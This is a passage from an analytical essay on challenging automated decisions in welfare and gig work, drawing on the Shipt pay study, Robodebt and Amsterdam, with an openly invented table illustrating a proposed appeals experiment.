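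Organisers began by collecting screenshots of workers' pay histories and typing the figures into a spreadsheet. This took too long, so Dan Calacci of MIT worked with them on a tool that could read screenshots sent by text message. The organisers chose text messages over a website because many workers didn't own a computer. Workers helped set the questions through the organisers. In return for their data, anyone who sent enough orders could ask what the old formula would have paid.

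The calculation was simple because Shipt had published the old formula. For one $187.55 order in the study's sample data, the old formula would have paid the worker $19.07, but the worker got $14.00.

Calacci and Pentland analysed 5,271 orders from 140 workers. Under Shipt's new formula, average pay rose by $0.57 an order, but about 41% of workers earned less than they would have under the old one. Half of those workers lost at least 10%. Shipt's defenders and critics could both cite accurate figures. The workers who lost money tended to lose it every week, so their losses didn't even out over time.

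Organisers recruited volunteers through online forums, and workers with pay cuts may have been keener to join, so the 41% figure can't be applied to Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. The comparison for each worker is stronger because it uses her own orders, although some errors in reading the screenshots may have remained.

In October 2020, Coworker.org, a non-profit worker organisation involved in the project, publicised Calacci's findings in *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. Some workers went on strike that month and demanded to know how the company set their pay. Calacci and Pentland don't report that Shipt published the new formula or restored the old one. The workers had noticed the problem, explained it and gathered evidence of it, but they had no one to turn to who could order the company to respond.

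### Why the cases can't isolate the effect of understanding

A case history can't show how much difference people's understanding made. We can't rerun Robodebt with better-informed claimants, and court cases, press coverage and politics all changed at the same time. People who understood the problem often had support from lawyers or organisations too. These four cases are also well known, so we can learn little from them about objections that failed without public attention.

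In Amsterdam, the same council objected to particular variables and to the project itself, with the same knowledge in both cases. The city acted on the first objection but initially rejected the second. This suggests that what people ask an institution to give up can matter more than how well they understand the system. But the two objections differed greatly in how much they asked the city to give up, so this example doesn't show how much understanding matters.

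### Feeling fairly treated and winning a correction

An agency can make people happier with a decision without correcting any mistakes. Researchers who study appeals therefore need to measure both.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of what benefit recipients think about AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly, and most of the opposition remained. This suggests that adding an appeals form won't win claimants over. Because the right was hypothetical, the study doesn't show whether people would use a real one or whether it would get wrong decisions changed.

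A better experiment would randomly vary the letters an agency sends with its decisions. Independent reviewers would later examine a random sample of the cases, including those where nobody objected. The results below are invented.

| Letter | Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual letter | 3.5 | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
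| Adds a friendly account of how the software works | 4.6 | 21 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Lists the facts used and explains how to dispute them | 3.7 | 38 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

If the agency measured only how people felt, it would choose the friendly letter. The list of facts nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions that get corrected but hardly improves the rating, perhaps because it makes people notice how much the agency knows about them. The last column is needed because a reviewer could correct every mistake by granting every appeal.

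About 100 wrong decisions for each letter would give a good chance of detecting an increase from 20% to 38%. If one decision in ten is wrong, the reviewers would have to check about 1,000 cases for each letter to find that many. That is a lot of work, but an agency that decides thousands of claims a month could spread it over a year.

Fair treatment matters even when the decision is right, because a claimant who gets a prompt answer from a polite reviewer may accept a refusal and spend less time worrying about it. But Robodebt's victims needed their money back, and a clearer letter about income averaging wouldn't have made the debts lawful.

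### Does AI literacy shift the burden to individuals?

Critics of AI literacy programmes worry that the programmes make claimants responsible for faults that an agency should prevent. If the agency offers a free course and a claimant doesn't attend, officials may find it easier to blame her for failing to appeal. Learning to challenge a score also takes time from people who may already be ill, short of money or caring for children. Calacci and Pentland quote the legal scholar Valerio De Stefano on workplace algorithms: "individuals should not be left alone to cope with the intricacies of this technology".

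People often don't use their rights when they don't know what to ask. Even a careful agency will make mistakes, and sometimes only the claimant knows the relevant fact, such as that her son moved out in March. If nobody tells her that she can dispute the record, the mistake may go uncorrected even if the appeals office is good.

Robodebt mostly supports the critics. Many people objected, some with legal expertise, but ministers and officials continued the scheme. The Dutch parents couldn't have learned about the risk profiles from a course, because the government hadn't disclosed them. At Shipt, workers needed months of help from a researcher to prove what the company could have told them immediately. Calacci and Pentland add that no worker group had since adopted the tool without researchers' involvement.

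Some evidence also supports the reply. Amsterdam's Participation Council got variables removed after staff explained the model in detail, and Shipt's workers used the old pay formula to put a figure on what they had suspected. But in both cases people learned about one system and acted as a group, which is quite different from sending each claimant on a general AI course.

The cases are poor evidence of how often people leave their rights unused, because accounts of them focus on people who spoke up. Roughly 381,000 Australians paid money they didn't owe, but that total doesn't separate those who objected without success from those who never objected, so it can't show how many would have benefited from better information.

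The claimant should have to do only the tasks that depend on what she alone knows. The agency should tell her that it used a score, list the facts behind the decision, name the person who can change the decision, and pause any debt collection during the review. It should also test the score for bias. Teaching for claimants can then focus on checking facts and meeting deadlines. The EU's AI literacy duty doesn't require agencies to do any of this.

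When a court or government rejects the method itself, people can benefit without understanding it. Australia cancelled the debts it had calculated by averaging, even for people who hadn't complained. But someone first had to take the government to court, and that person or their lawyer had to know that the calculation could be challenged.
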